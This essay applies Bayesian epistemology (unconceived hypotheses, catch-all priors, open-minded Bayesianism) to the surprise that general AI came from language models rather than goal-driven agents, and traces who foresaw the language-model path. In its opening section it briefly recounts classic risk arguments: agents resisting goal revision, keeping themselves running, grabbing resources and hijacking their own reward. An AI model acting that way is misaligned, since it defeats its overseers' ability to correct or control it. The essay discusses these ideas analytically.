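# Unconceived hypotheses and the language-model surprise: how to update beliefs about AI risk after a path few had considered

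## What was the language-model surprise, and why does it trouble Bayesian updating?

Most of the central arguments about risk from advanced artificial intelligence date from the 2000s and 2010s, when every program was confined to a narrow range of tasks. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Writers had to guess what such a system would look like, and they usually guessed that it would be an agent, a program that picks whatever actions best serve its goal. The first systems with any real generality were instead large neural networks that had learned to predict human text, which their developers then tuned into assistants. This mismatch is the language-model surprise. It is a problem for the theory of rational belief as well as for forecasters, because the standard account of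 how evidence should change an opinion, the Bayesian one, assumes that the true answer was already among the possibilities under consideration.

### The expected agent and the text predictor

By 2018 the older picture of AI risk was settled enough to be surveyed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) takes intelligence to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and much of the worry follows from that definition. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Its goal need not be a good one, because on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal. And nearly any goal gives an agent reason to keep itself running, protect the goal from revision and gather resources. In Bostrom's stock example, retold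 in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a machine that must make a million paperclips has an incentive to turn the whole planet into equipment for recounting them, because it can never be quite certain of the count. Reinforcement learning looked like the way to build such an agent. The designer defines a numerical reward, and training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes expected reward. Programs of this sort had beaten the best human players at Go and other games. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) still defended reinforcement learning as a path to AGI, while granting that the default way for an agent to go wrong was to hijack its own reward.

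The path that came first starts from a simpler task, estimating which word comes next in a text. The idea of a language model that does this goes back at least to Claude Shannon in the mid-twentieth century. In the late 2010s, better hardware and a new network design, the transformer, made it possible on a much larger scale. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions. Burden and colleagues describe the results as surprisingly general: OpenAI's GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise articles, answer questions and write poems, all from a prompt that described the task or gave a few examples. The second stage, tuning, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Then they collect human ratings of its outputs, train another network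 to predict those ratings, and use the predicted rating as a reward. This last step is reinforcement learning, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly counts most state-of-the-art systems as using it. In the early assistants, though, it refined a network whose abilities came mostly from imitating people.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that the two pictures are further apart than their training methods alone suggest. In the older picture, the trained policy and the agent are the same thing, so one can ask what the system wants. A text predictor can write out a smuggler's plans, and would as readily continue a story in which a character with the opposite aim foils them. The character has a goal in some sense, but it is much less clear that the network does. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed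 the shift from game-playing agents to language models and said that the classical threat scenario "doesn't directly apply". Researchers also could not treat language models as irrelevant to more advanced AI. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with safety researchers from March 2023 to February 2024, many respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up and modified relative of GPT-4.

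### Bayes' rule and a small example

Bayesians represent how strongly a person believes a claim as a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. First, a reasoner's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should sum to 1. This set is the reasoner's hypothesis space. Second, when evidence arrives, the reasoner should reduce the credence in every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor, so that they again sum to 1. Philosophers call this conditionalization. Because the factor is common, a possibility that was twice as credible as another before the evidence is still twice as credible afterwards, if the evidence rules out neither.

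Most evidence is merely more probable on one hypothesis than on another, and then odds are easier to work with. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Dividing the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under another gives the likelihood ratio. In the odds form of the rule, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it, prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds. For hypotheses A and B and evidence E:

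P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

Suppose a reasoner in 2018 thinks AGI will come either from reinforcement learning (A) or from engineers copying a human brain in software (B), a route also mentioned in the survey by Everitt and colleagues. The reasoner considers the two equally probable. In 2020 news comes that a network trained only to predict text can do arithmetic and answer questions. Suppose this news had a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. These probabilities, like all those that follow, are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 2, so even odds become 2 to 1, and credence in A rises from a half to two thirds.

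The total of 0.15 is the probability the reasoner gave the news beforehand. The news was a surprise because neither hypothesis had made it likely. But the surprise doesn't affect the updated odds, because only the ratio of the likelihoods changes them. Likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.001 would also have moved even odds to 2 to 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is perverse. After seeing a text predictor do things nobody specifically trained it to do, the reasoner has become more confident that AGI will come from reinforcement learning.

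### A hypothesis that starts at nothing

The reasoning goes wrong because it leaves out a third hypothesis, L, that general AI will grow out of text prediction. In this example, the news would have had a probability of 0.9 if L were true. The table compares the reasoner who never thought of L with one who gave it a prior probability of 5 percent.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the news | Prior without L | Posterior without L | Prior with L at 5% | Posterior with L at 5% |
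|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| B: brain copying | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| L: text prediction | 0.9 | none | none | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The second reasoner was badly wrong about L but recovers quickly. If a second piece of news arrives with the same likelihoods, independent of the first given each hypothesis, this reasoner's credence in L rises to about 63 percent. The first reasoner, given the same two pieces of news, becomes 80 percent confident in A. Further evidence of this kind moves the two further apart.

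Evidence can turn a small credence into a large one, but it can't raise a credence of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that surprising evidence entailed by a hypothesis significantly raises the credence in that hypothesis, "unless it is zero to begin with". Someone who has never thought of L has not assigned it any credence, not even zero. But their credences in A and B already sum to 1, so when they think of L, they must either give it zero, where it will stay, or take credence away from A and B. Conditionalization has no rule for taking it away, since having a new idea is not the same as learning that an old possibility is false. The news itself may cause the same problem, because a person who had never imagined a text predictor doing sums had no likelihoods for that event to put into the formula.

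The language-model surprise differs from ordinary surprise, which Bayesians handle well. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions observed starlight bending near the Sun. Physicists were surprised, and their confidence in general relativity rightly rose a good deal. But Einstein had predicted the effect years earlier, so the theory was already in the hypothesis space, perhaps with a small credence, and could gain what its rivals lost.

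Philosophers call the harder case the problem of new theories, or of awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. Sara Aronowitz gives an example in *The Problem of New Theories*. She is about 50 percent confident that her roommate has been shopping, and when she finds pears in the fridge, her confidence rises to about 80 percent. That update is conditionalization. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to her that a friend who grows pears may have dropped in. Removing possibilities and rescaling the rest cannot produce that thought, because the friend's visit was not among the possibilities she started with.

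The gap comes partly from how the theory was built. As Aronowitz recounts, Leonard Savage founded his decision theory in 1954 on the maxim "look before you leap", which in its full form requires a person to make a single plan covering the entire world. Savage thought this preposterous if carried to extremes. He expected real people to work on small, self-contained problems instead, but admitted that he could not state general criteria for choosing them. Bayesian updating works well within such a problem, but a new hypothesis forces a person to move to a different one.

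A defender can reply that the ideal Bayesian starts with every possible theory, so no theory is ever new. Clark Glymour, who raised the problem in 1980, expected this reply and thought it conceded too much, because Bayesians also want to explain how good scientific argument works, and even ideal scientific argument has to deal with new theories. The reply is also little help to someone in 2020 who has a short list of scenarios and sees a chatbot that fits none of them.

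The obvious practical remedy is to start over: add L to the list of hypotheses, assign the priors one should have had, and update on all the evidence again. Some Bayesians would not object, since they hold that credences should depend only on a person's present total evidence, not on earlier credences. But anyone who chooses a 2018 prior for L after using ChatGPT already knows what happened, and it is hard to be sure that this knowledge didn't influence the number.

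### Three questions that people run together

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) asks whether the arrival of language models should change estimates of existential risk, and then whether it is time to abandon the classic arguments entirely. These are different questions, and a third one, about what people should have expected, underlies both.

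How probable the language-model path should have seemed in, say, 2018 depends on the evidence someone could have had then about text prediction and rival approaches. The outcome does not settle the question. A possibility that deserves 5 percent still comes true one time in twenty, and someone who gave it 5 percent for good reasons made no error.

*What does the path imply about risk?* Here what counts is how dangerous the new path is compared with the ones people had expected. Write C for catastrophe. Before anyone knows which path will come first, the probability of C is an average over the paths, weighted by how probable each one is. Subtracting that average from the probability of C given L shows how far learning L should move the estimate:

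change in P(C) = (1 − P(L)) × (P(C | L) − P(C | not L))

The second factor alone determines whether the estimate rises or falls. If the new path is exactly as dangerous as the old ones, the estimate should not change, however surprising the path was. The first factor scales the change, and it is larger the less a person expected L. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 on the language-model path and 0.3 otherwise. Someone who gave L a 5 percent chance goes from 0.29 to 0.10. Someone who gave it 50 percent goes only from 0.20 to 0.10, because their estimate already gave half its weight to the safer path. If the two probabilities of catastrophe are swapped, both people should become more worried by the same amounts. So the fact that few people expected language models is not a reason for optimism or pessimism until we compare the dangers of the paths.

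The natural way to test a worldview, meaning a bundle of core claims and auxiliary assumptions about how advanced AI will arrive and behave, is again a likelihood ratio. A worldview that gave the language-model path a probability of 0.01 loses no ground to a rival that also gave it 0.01, but the odds shift by a factor of twenty towards a rival that gave it 0.2. A bad forecast therefore counts against the people who made it only if their rivals forecast better. A person's failure of imagination is also different from a false claim. *Simulators* recounts how its author played with small text-generating networks in the 2010s without asking what would happen if they kept improving, and calls this a "huge mistake". That is a fair criticism of one's own curiosity, but it has no bearing on whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

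The calculations for risk and for worldviews both require an estimate of how probable the language-model path was beforehand, and someone who had never thought of the path has no such estimate.

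## Was the language-model path unconceived, or only thought unlikely?

An unconceived hypothesis is one that a particular reasoner has never formulated, so whether the language-model path was unconceived differs from person to person. One writer may have known about it for decades while another, working on the same problem, had never thought of it. What people published before 2020 is the best evidence of who had thought of it, but it is imperfect because a writer can think of something and leave it out.

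### Four ways to miss a path

Someone who did not expect language models may never have considered the possibility. If so, they need a rule for adding a new hypothesis, which conditionalization doesn't supply.

Someone else may have considered the language-model path and judged it improbable. Bayes' rule applies to this case without modification, as it did for the reasoner who gave text prediction a prior probability of 5 percent. The remaining question is whether the low prior was reasonable.

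*Language models surprised us* describes a clear example of an outcome that was only thought unlikely. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated how well the best AI model would do in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 percent accuracy and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model got 50 percent. The forecasters could easily conceive of that score, since it was on the scale they were using, but they gave it almost no probability, so a wider spread of probability would have helped them more than a new idea.

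Assigning a low probability to something that later happens is not always a mistake, though. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened, since nobody can yet say which abilities will emerge at which scale. He changed his mind quickly once he saw the empirical case, which is the correct Bayesian response to strong evidence for something one had thought unlikely.

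A person may also have held a hypothesis that covered the language-model path without describing it, such as "the first general AI will be an oracle, a machine that answers questions". This person can update on new evidence, but may badly misjudge how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose they give the oracle hypothesis a credence of 0.3 and picture a formal reasoner working through a database. They think there is only a 0.02 chance that such a machine would write passable poems, compared with a 0.1 chance for the first general AI if it is not an oracle. When they see an AI write passable poems, their credence in the oracle hypothesis falls from 0.3 to about 0.08.

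Now suppose it had occurred to them that a text predictor would also count as an oracle. They give this version a third of the oracle hypothesis's probability, and think it would write poems with probability 0.9. The likelihood under the oracle hypothesis is an average over its versions:

P(poems | oracle) = (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31

With this likelihood, the same poems raise the credence in an oracle from 30 percent to about 57 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but coarse hypotheses really can cause this kind of reversal. Splitting the old hypothesis into finer ones and recalculating the likelihoods fixes the problem. The split itself does not lower the probability of the rival hypotheses.

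Finally, a person may have expected all the pieces, but in a different order or at a different time. If they were sure that machines would master both language and science on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), learning that language came first should change their view of how hard the two skills are relative to each other, along with any plan that relied on the old order, but not their view of where AI will end up. This case is worth treating separately because so much of what the person believed can stay the same, though it is arguably another low-probability judgement, since a person can consider "language long before science" and think it unlikely.

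### Text prediction before language models

The idea that a good enough text predictor would be intelligent is older than most writing about AI risk. Matt Mahoney's 1999 paper *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* argued that predicting the next characters of ordinary text seems to require the same knowledge of the world as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. For example, someone who can answer "What are roses?" can also complete "Roses are ___".

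Compression is relevant because anyone with a good predictor can build a good compressor. If a model M assigns a text x the probability M(x), a code based on the model can store the text in about −log₂ M(x) bits. A character that the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one that it gave a probability of one sixteenth takes 4. The average number of bits is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the language itself. Developers minimize this same quantity, up to a constant factor, when they pretrain a language model, so Mahoney had the training objective two decades before GPT-3.

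The claim became more public in 2006. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) called modelling text "AI-hard" and argued that ideal compression, if it were possible, would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. That August the AI theorist Marcus Hutter offered 50,000 euros for compressing the first 100 megabytes of Wikipedia below the existing record of 18 megabytes. According to the contest's website, quoted in KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006), a compressor better than its predecessors "likely has to be smart(er)". The contest still runs, with a one-gigabyte file and a nominal prize of 500,000 euros. Its stated motivation, in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, is still that compression ratios can measure intelligence.

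So two parts of the language-model path, prediction as the objective and human text as the data, were in print long before 2020. But the contest's rules in effect screen out models of the scale that later succeeded. They allow roughly one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and they count the size of the program as well as the compressed file. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls the prize "impeccable in theory, but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws", meaning the regularities by which larger networks with more training text predict better. By Gwern's arithmetic, a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text has to compress about 800 terabytes before the saving makes up for its extra size, and the contest supplies one gigabyte.

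Mahoney had conceived of the method, but he underestimated the scale too. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, an undated page about his doctoral work, he suggested that the AI problem was close to being solved and that a solution would need between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training data. The contest's one-gigabyte file is in the middle of that range, and Gwern notes that GPT-3 already used far more.

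Hutter is an odder case, because in 2018 he also co-wrote the survey of AGI safety that took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals. His mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, predicts what it will observe next by giving more weight to shorter explanations of what it has observed so far, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Prediction is one component of this agent, so someone who thinks this way has good reason to sponsor research on prediction and can still consistently expect the finished system to be a reward maximizer. The theory neither ruled out nor suggested that a predictor of human text could become generally useful on its own, before anyone had built the rest of the agent.

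### Oracles, tools and services

Writers on AI risk did consider systems other than autonomous agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide audience, Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems into four classes. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-range aims on its own. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals. A chatbot fits the oracle class quite well, and arguably the tool class too, so Bostrom's hypothesis space did have a place for language models.

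But these classes describe what a system does for its user and leave open how anyone would build it, and Bostrom's picture of that was quite different from what happened. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay from about ten years later, quotes his account of how programmers would use advanced AI. The programmer would "specify a formal criterion of what counts as success", and the AI would search for a solution that met it. A programmer who uses a modern coding assistant describes the task in ordinary English, and the assistant usually does what the programmer meant. Bostrom's coarse hypothesis covered this outcome, but his detailed picture didn't, and he based his warning about solutions that satisfy the criterion in some radically unintended way on the detailed picture.

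The essay also claims that the community where these worries developed found general AI "barely even conceivable" unless it was a utility maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value. This is too strong as a description of Bostrom, who made separate classes for oracles and tools, but it may well be accurate about what readers took away from him. The essay says its author noticed the assumption only on reading Bostrom's book, years after absorbing the argument from others.

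Formal objectives were still the usual way to illustrate AI risk in 2017. In a talk that year, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares blamed an objective function that left out most of what Mickey cared about. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) reproduces the talk alongside MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which shows that MIRI did not expect anyone to write the objective by hand. The agenda compared human intentions to pictures of cats. Writing a rule that identifies cats is hopeless, but a program can learn to identify them from examples, and perhaps a machine could learn values from training data in the same way. That hypothesis is broad enough to include learning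 from text, but the agenda was describing a value-learning component for an agent, which is narrower than a network that picks up human concepts as a by-product of predicting sentences.

In *Human Compatible* (2019) and in earlier talks, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that machines could learn what humans want from the enormous written record of people doing things and of other people approving or objecting. This record would give evidence about human preferences to a machine whose purpose was to satisfy them. Russell did not propose that imitating the record would make the machine generally competent.

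Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task for people, with no single agent behind them. Such a collection would be general without being an agent, and it resembles today's market for AI assistants more than Bostrom's sovereign does. But in Drexler's account the generality came from many specialized systems, whereas GPT-3 had it in a single network.

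In his 2016 writing on "prosaic" AI alignment, Paul Christiano asked researchers to plan for the possibility that AGI would come from scaling up techniques much like those already in use, with no new insight into the nature of intelligence. That possibility includes the language-model path, but it also includes scaled-up versions of the game-playing programs that most people had in mind, and Christiano did not single out text prediction. A year later, before anyone had a capable text predictor, he and several colleagues used rewards learned from human comparisons to train programs on Atari games and simulated robots. The same procedure later became the last step in tuning language models into assistants.

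Gwern's essay on the scaling hypothesis (2020) combined more of the relevant ideas than any of these. It argued that a large enough network trained only to predict would keep acquiring abilities that nobody had programmed, because anything that helps prediction, including reasoning, is worth learning. However, the essay was a response to GPT-3, so it can't show that people had considered the path beforehand. Some people at OpenAI must have given the idea a fair amount of credence before then, or the company would hardly have paid to train GPT-3. But that doesn't mean the idea was familiar to people who wrote about AI risk.

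### The sentence in English

The clearest evidence of a mistake about the order in which AI capabilities would arrive concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and probably the most influential of the early writers on AI risk. In an online discussion in 2010, a sceptic could imagine a machine that might someday understand an English sentence, but found it incredible that one would ever control Earth's destiny. Another participant replied that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky answered "Well said", and added that he would have to try to remember the tagline.

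Barnett cites the exchange to support a guess that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand natural language only just before AGI, too late for anyone to use that understanding to make AI safe. On this reading, the sentence is about how hard it is for machines to understand language, and GPT-4 is evidence against it, because GPT-4 handles English sentences very well and does not control Earth's destiny.

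Others read it as a claim about speed. The participant who wrote the sentence compared the sceptic to someone in the 1950s who could picture a computer playing legal chess but not one beating several grandmasters at once. That gap took a few decades to close, and the participant doubted that the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long. On this reading, the sentence isn't false yet. Whether it is false also depends on what "understanding" covers. Someone objected at the time that people could once have said the same about playing good chess, and would have been wrong. Others answered that understanding a sentence requires a much deeper model of the world than playing a game does. A person who thinks understanding requires that deeper model can deny that GPT-4 has tested the claim at all.

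The context favours the reading about speed, since the chess comparison is about how long things take. The phrase "modestly harder" still suggests that the author expected the two achievements to come fairly close together. Yudkowsky's two words of praise for somebody else's comparison are weak evidence of what he himself believed.

A later statement by Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, is much better evidence. As Barnett quotes him, Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early (e.g., before it can match humans in general science ability)". He called this an update to some of their models of AI. The example in parentheses shows that they were wrong about the order, because they expected language ability to arrive alongside or after abilities that in fact came later. Neither man had doubted that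 a superintelligence would be good at language, and Barnett says explicitly that he isn't accusing them of doubting it.

Such a mistake affects any belief about the years before superintelligence, though not the predicted endpoint, and Yudkowsky has long maintained that endpoints are easier to predict than paths. If fluent machines arrive only just before superintelligence, nobody has time to study them or use them for safety work, and a researcher in 2010 would have been sensible to plan without them. If they arrive a decade or more earlier, that plan was based on a false assumption, whether or not language ability makes alignment easier.

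### Which parts were missing from whom

The language-model path has four parts: training a model to predict, using human text as the data, tuning the model into an assistant, and reaching generality before agency. For each writer who published before GPT-3, the table shows which of these parts were in the proposals described above.

| Part of the path | Had it in view | Built their picture without it |
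|---|---|---|
| Prediction as the objective | Mahoney, Hutter | Bostrom, Christiano, Russell, Drexler |
| Human text as the data | Mahoney, Hutter, Russell | Bostrom, Christiano |
| Tuning into an assistant | Christiano, for games and robots | Mahoney, Hutter, Bostrom |
| Generality before agency | Bostrom and Drexler, coarsely; Mahoney, by implication | Hutter in 2018, Russell |

Somebody had considered each part of the path, but none of these writers had considered all four. "Unconceived" is therefore too strong a word for the field as a whole, though it is about right for most of the individual writers if it refers to the combination. The writers on risk most consistently missed the idea of prediction as the objective, and that objective also explains why a single network turned out to be so general.

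Having thought of the parts doesn't settle how probable someone should have found the whole. Suppose a person in 2018 gave a probability of 0.3 to the first general AI having prediction as its main training objective, and 0.4 to human text being its main data. Both numbers are illustrative. The rules of probability require only that the credence in both together lie between 0 and 0.3:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

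A person could satisfy this with a credence of 0.25 or 0.001. To choose between them, they would have had to ask how well the two ideas fit together, and someone who had never considered the ideas together had no reason to ask. This person already had the concepts they needed and only had to notice the combination. Someone who had never considered prediction as a route to general AI was in a harder position in 2018, because they could at most have reserved some probability for a route they couldn't describe.

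## Can probability be held in reserve for what nobody has thought of?

The obvious way to reserve probability for a route that nobody can describe is to put one more entry at the bottom of the list, "something else". Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. If H₁ to Hₙ are the explicit hypotheses, no two of which can both be true, then the catch-all K denies all of them at once, and a reasoner's credences must satisfy

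P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) + P(K) = 1

Suppose someone in 2018 had split 95 percent of their credence between reinforcement learning and brain copying and left 5 percent for K. When they later thought of text prediction, they could have given it some of that 5 percent.

### A well that can run dry

In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all hypothesis part of a theory of scientific inference. He wanted a milder Bayesianism that suited real science, and he thought it had to include open-mindedness about theories nobody had proposed yet. But *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) recounts that Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical weight, unlike the other hypotheses. He preferred to treat each investigation as setting up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse", within which strict calculation with probabilities is possible (quoted in de Canson,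 *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, 2024).

John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) considers what would happen if people did draw on the catch-all for numbers. Earman pictured it as a well of probability for unborn theories. Each time scientists formulate a new theory, they shave it off the catch-all, which leaves a smaller catch-all K′ behind:

P(K) = P(new theory) + P(K′)

Earman was not satisfied with this picture, because the probability left in the catch-all shrinks with every new theory. Suppose the catch-all starts at 20 percent and each new theory takes half of what is left (again, illustrative numbers). The first gets 10 percent and the tenth gets about 0.02 percent. To reach the same odds against an old rival, the tenth theory needs evidence about 500 times as strong as the first one did, merely because people thought of it later. Strong evidence can make up for a low starting probability,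 but Earman worried that some theories would start too low to have a real chance.

He also thought that shaving misdescribes scientific revolutions. Under shaving, the older theories keep exactly the credence they had, because the new theory takes all of its credence from the catch-all. Earman's example, which Romanovskiy (2022) recounts in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, is Einstein's special theory of relativity. It drew credence away from the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham as soon as it appeared. Someone who thinks of text prediction for the first time might likewise become less confident in reinforcement learning before seeing any new evidence.

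### What does "something else" predict?

Even if everyone agreed to give K 5 percent, they would still need its likelihood to apply Bayes' rule. The statistician Barnard, in *The “catch-all” factor*, raised this problem with Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962. Savage had said that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", though he admitted that the probability of a particular observation under it would be vague. Barnard asked him how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else", and answered himself that we do not know.

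Like the oracle hypothesis, the catch-all has a likelihood that is an average over its versions:

P(E | K) = P(K₁ | K) × P(E | K₁) + P(K₂ | K) × P(E | K₂) + …

But someone who splits the oracle hypothesis can name its versions and weigh them, whereas nobody can name K₁. Wenmackers and Romeijn make the problem precise by treating a hypothesis as a set of probability assignments to the possible evidence. The catch-all contains every assignment that no known theory produces. Some of these give the evidence we observe a probability of 1 and others give it 0, so without weights their average could be almost anything in between.

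Giving the catch-all K the average likelihood of the explicit hypotheses, weighted by their priors, doesn't fill the gap, because the evidence then can't change K's probability. A reserve of 5 percent would stay at 5 percent however badly every theory on the list had failed. Romanovskiy mentions this convention and credits Michael Strevens with both raising it and quickly dismissing it.

Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, is more optimistic. He holds that Bayesian theory deals successfully with theories nobody has entertained. Romanovskiy explains that Maher refers to future theories by the order in which they will appear. A physicist can't say what the next theory of matter will be, but may well have an opinion about whether it will be simpler than the current ones, and may prefer to bet against it. Romanovskiy doubts that this helps much, because scientists judge a theory's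 simplicity by its content, and someone invited to bet on the seventh theory from now could reasonably decline.

The difficulty varies from case to case. In an example that Romanovskiy takes from Sherrilyn Roush, the only explicit hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, and the evidence is a positive test. "Something else" then means that she isn't pregnant, and its likelihood is the test's false positive rate. At the other extreme, suppose the explicit hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics and the evidence is a rare particle decay at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody knows how probable the decay would be if some unformulated theory were true instead. The hypothesis that general AI will come from neither reinforcement learning nor brain copying is more like the physics case.

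### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood, and ask how much of Bayesian reasoning still works without them. They call the resulting view open-minded Bayesianism, which has two forms.

In the vocal form, the reasoner writes the unknown quantities down as symbols. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1, and let x be the probability it gives the evidence. Let pᵢ be the prior that hypothesis Hᵢ would have if the list were complete. The posterior is then

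P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) pᵢ P(E | Hᵢ) / [(1 − τ) Σⱼ pⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) + τx]

Nobody can calculate this, because τ and x are unknown. But the denominator and the factor (1 − τ) are the same for every explicit hypothesis, so both cancel in the ratio of any two. The reasoner can still say that the evidence made one hypothesis a hundred times as probable as another, without saying how probable either is.

The silent form leaves out the catch-all. Every probability is conditional on the truth being on the list, and under that condition the reasoner behaves like any other Bayesian.

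Their main example is a food inspector who visits a restaurant unannounced. She orders five dishes and tests each one for a dangerous strain of *Salmonella*. In a clean kitchen, she assumes, each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection, and in a dirty one a 20 percent chance. She also assumes that her test strips are reliable. All five tests come out positive. The likelihoods are

P(five positives | clean) = 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

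P(five positives | dirty) = 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴

If she started out undecided, she should now think a dirty kitchen more than three million times as probable as a clean one. If she assumes that one of her two hypotheses is true, she is almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. Yet even a dirty kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits, so she wonders whether the strips were contaminated before she arrived. If they were, every test would come out positive whatever was in the food, and the likelihood of five positives would be 1.

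A standard Bayesian with two hypotheses can't make use of this thought, since all the probability is already taken. Wenmackers and Romeijn have the inspector go back and shave the new hypothesis off her catch-all, give it the prior it should have had before the tests, and then apply Bayes' rule to the evidence she already has. With equal priors for the three hypotheses, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Supposing that one of the three is true, their posterior is

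(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 1/3 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9997

An equal prior is rather high for a hypothesis about faulty strips. The table shows the results for other illustrative retroactive priors, with the remaining probability split equally between the two original hypotheses.

| Retroactive prior for contaminated strips | Posterior after five positives |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9997 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 |
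| 0.00016 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.06 |

An inspector who thinks that one batch of strips in a thousand is bad should still conclude that her batch probably is. A dirty kitchen becomes the better explanation only if she thinks bad batches are rarer than about one in 6,000. So choosing the prior after seeing the results matters little, unless she is inclined to pick an extremely small one. She may also have a record of past contamination, and Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using such base rates to set retroactive priors.

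The retroactive prior matters much more in the language-model case than in the inspector's. In the earlier example, the news about text prediction was six times as probable on the new hypothesis as on the old ones taken together, whereas the inspector's results are about 6,000 times as probable. With a factor of six, a retroactive prior of 5 percent gives a posterior of 24 percent, and a prior of 1 percent gives about 6 percent. Two people who agree about all the evidence could therefore reach very different posteriors because they disagree about what they should have thought in 2018.

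Neither form of open-mindedness works well alone. The vocal form complicates every calculation with unknown symbols. In the silent form, the inspector gives the new hypothesis a posterior when she thinks of it, and it is unclear whether the five positives influenced the number. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore combine the two. A reasoner stays silent until a new hypothesis turns up, then becomes vocal just long enough to set its prior and recalculate. Their rule also keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities fixed, a requirement known as reverse Bayesianism.

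This partly answers Earman. Nobody can see the reserve run out if its size was never stated, and τ may be very close to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that Earman's worry returns as soon as someone gives τ a value. Romanovskiy adds that a new theory can come to dominate its rivals in the comparison, as relativity did, even though no theory has a definite probability.

All the results are conditional on the hypotheses listed so far, a limitation Barnard had already complained about in 1962. Dennis Lindley, who took Savage's side, told him that a posterior probability only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, and that statisticians will add a brilliant new one if someone suggests it tomorrow. Barnard replied that two such probabilities needn't be comparable. If one investigator gives a hypothesis a probability of a third on one list of alternatives, and another gives a different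 hypothesis a third on a different list, it doesn't follow that they should act alike. Lindley said he would bet at two to one in both cases. "Only if you knew that the condition was true, but you do not," Barnard answered. Wenmackers and Romeijn face the same objection and accept the limitation. That seems acceptable for choosing between theories in physics, where a ranking is often enough, but less so for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

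### When a small remainder matters

Savage thought that leaving the catch-all vague would do little harm, because its probability is usually very small. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) proves that a very small probability does not guarantee that the harm is small.

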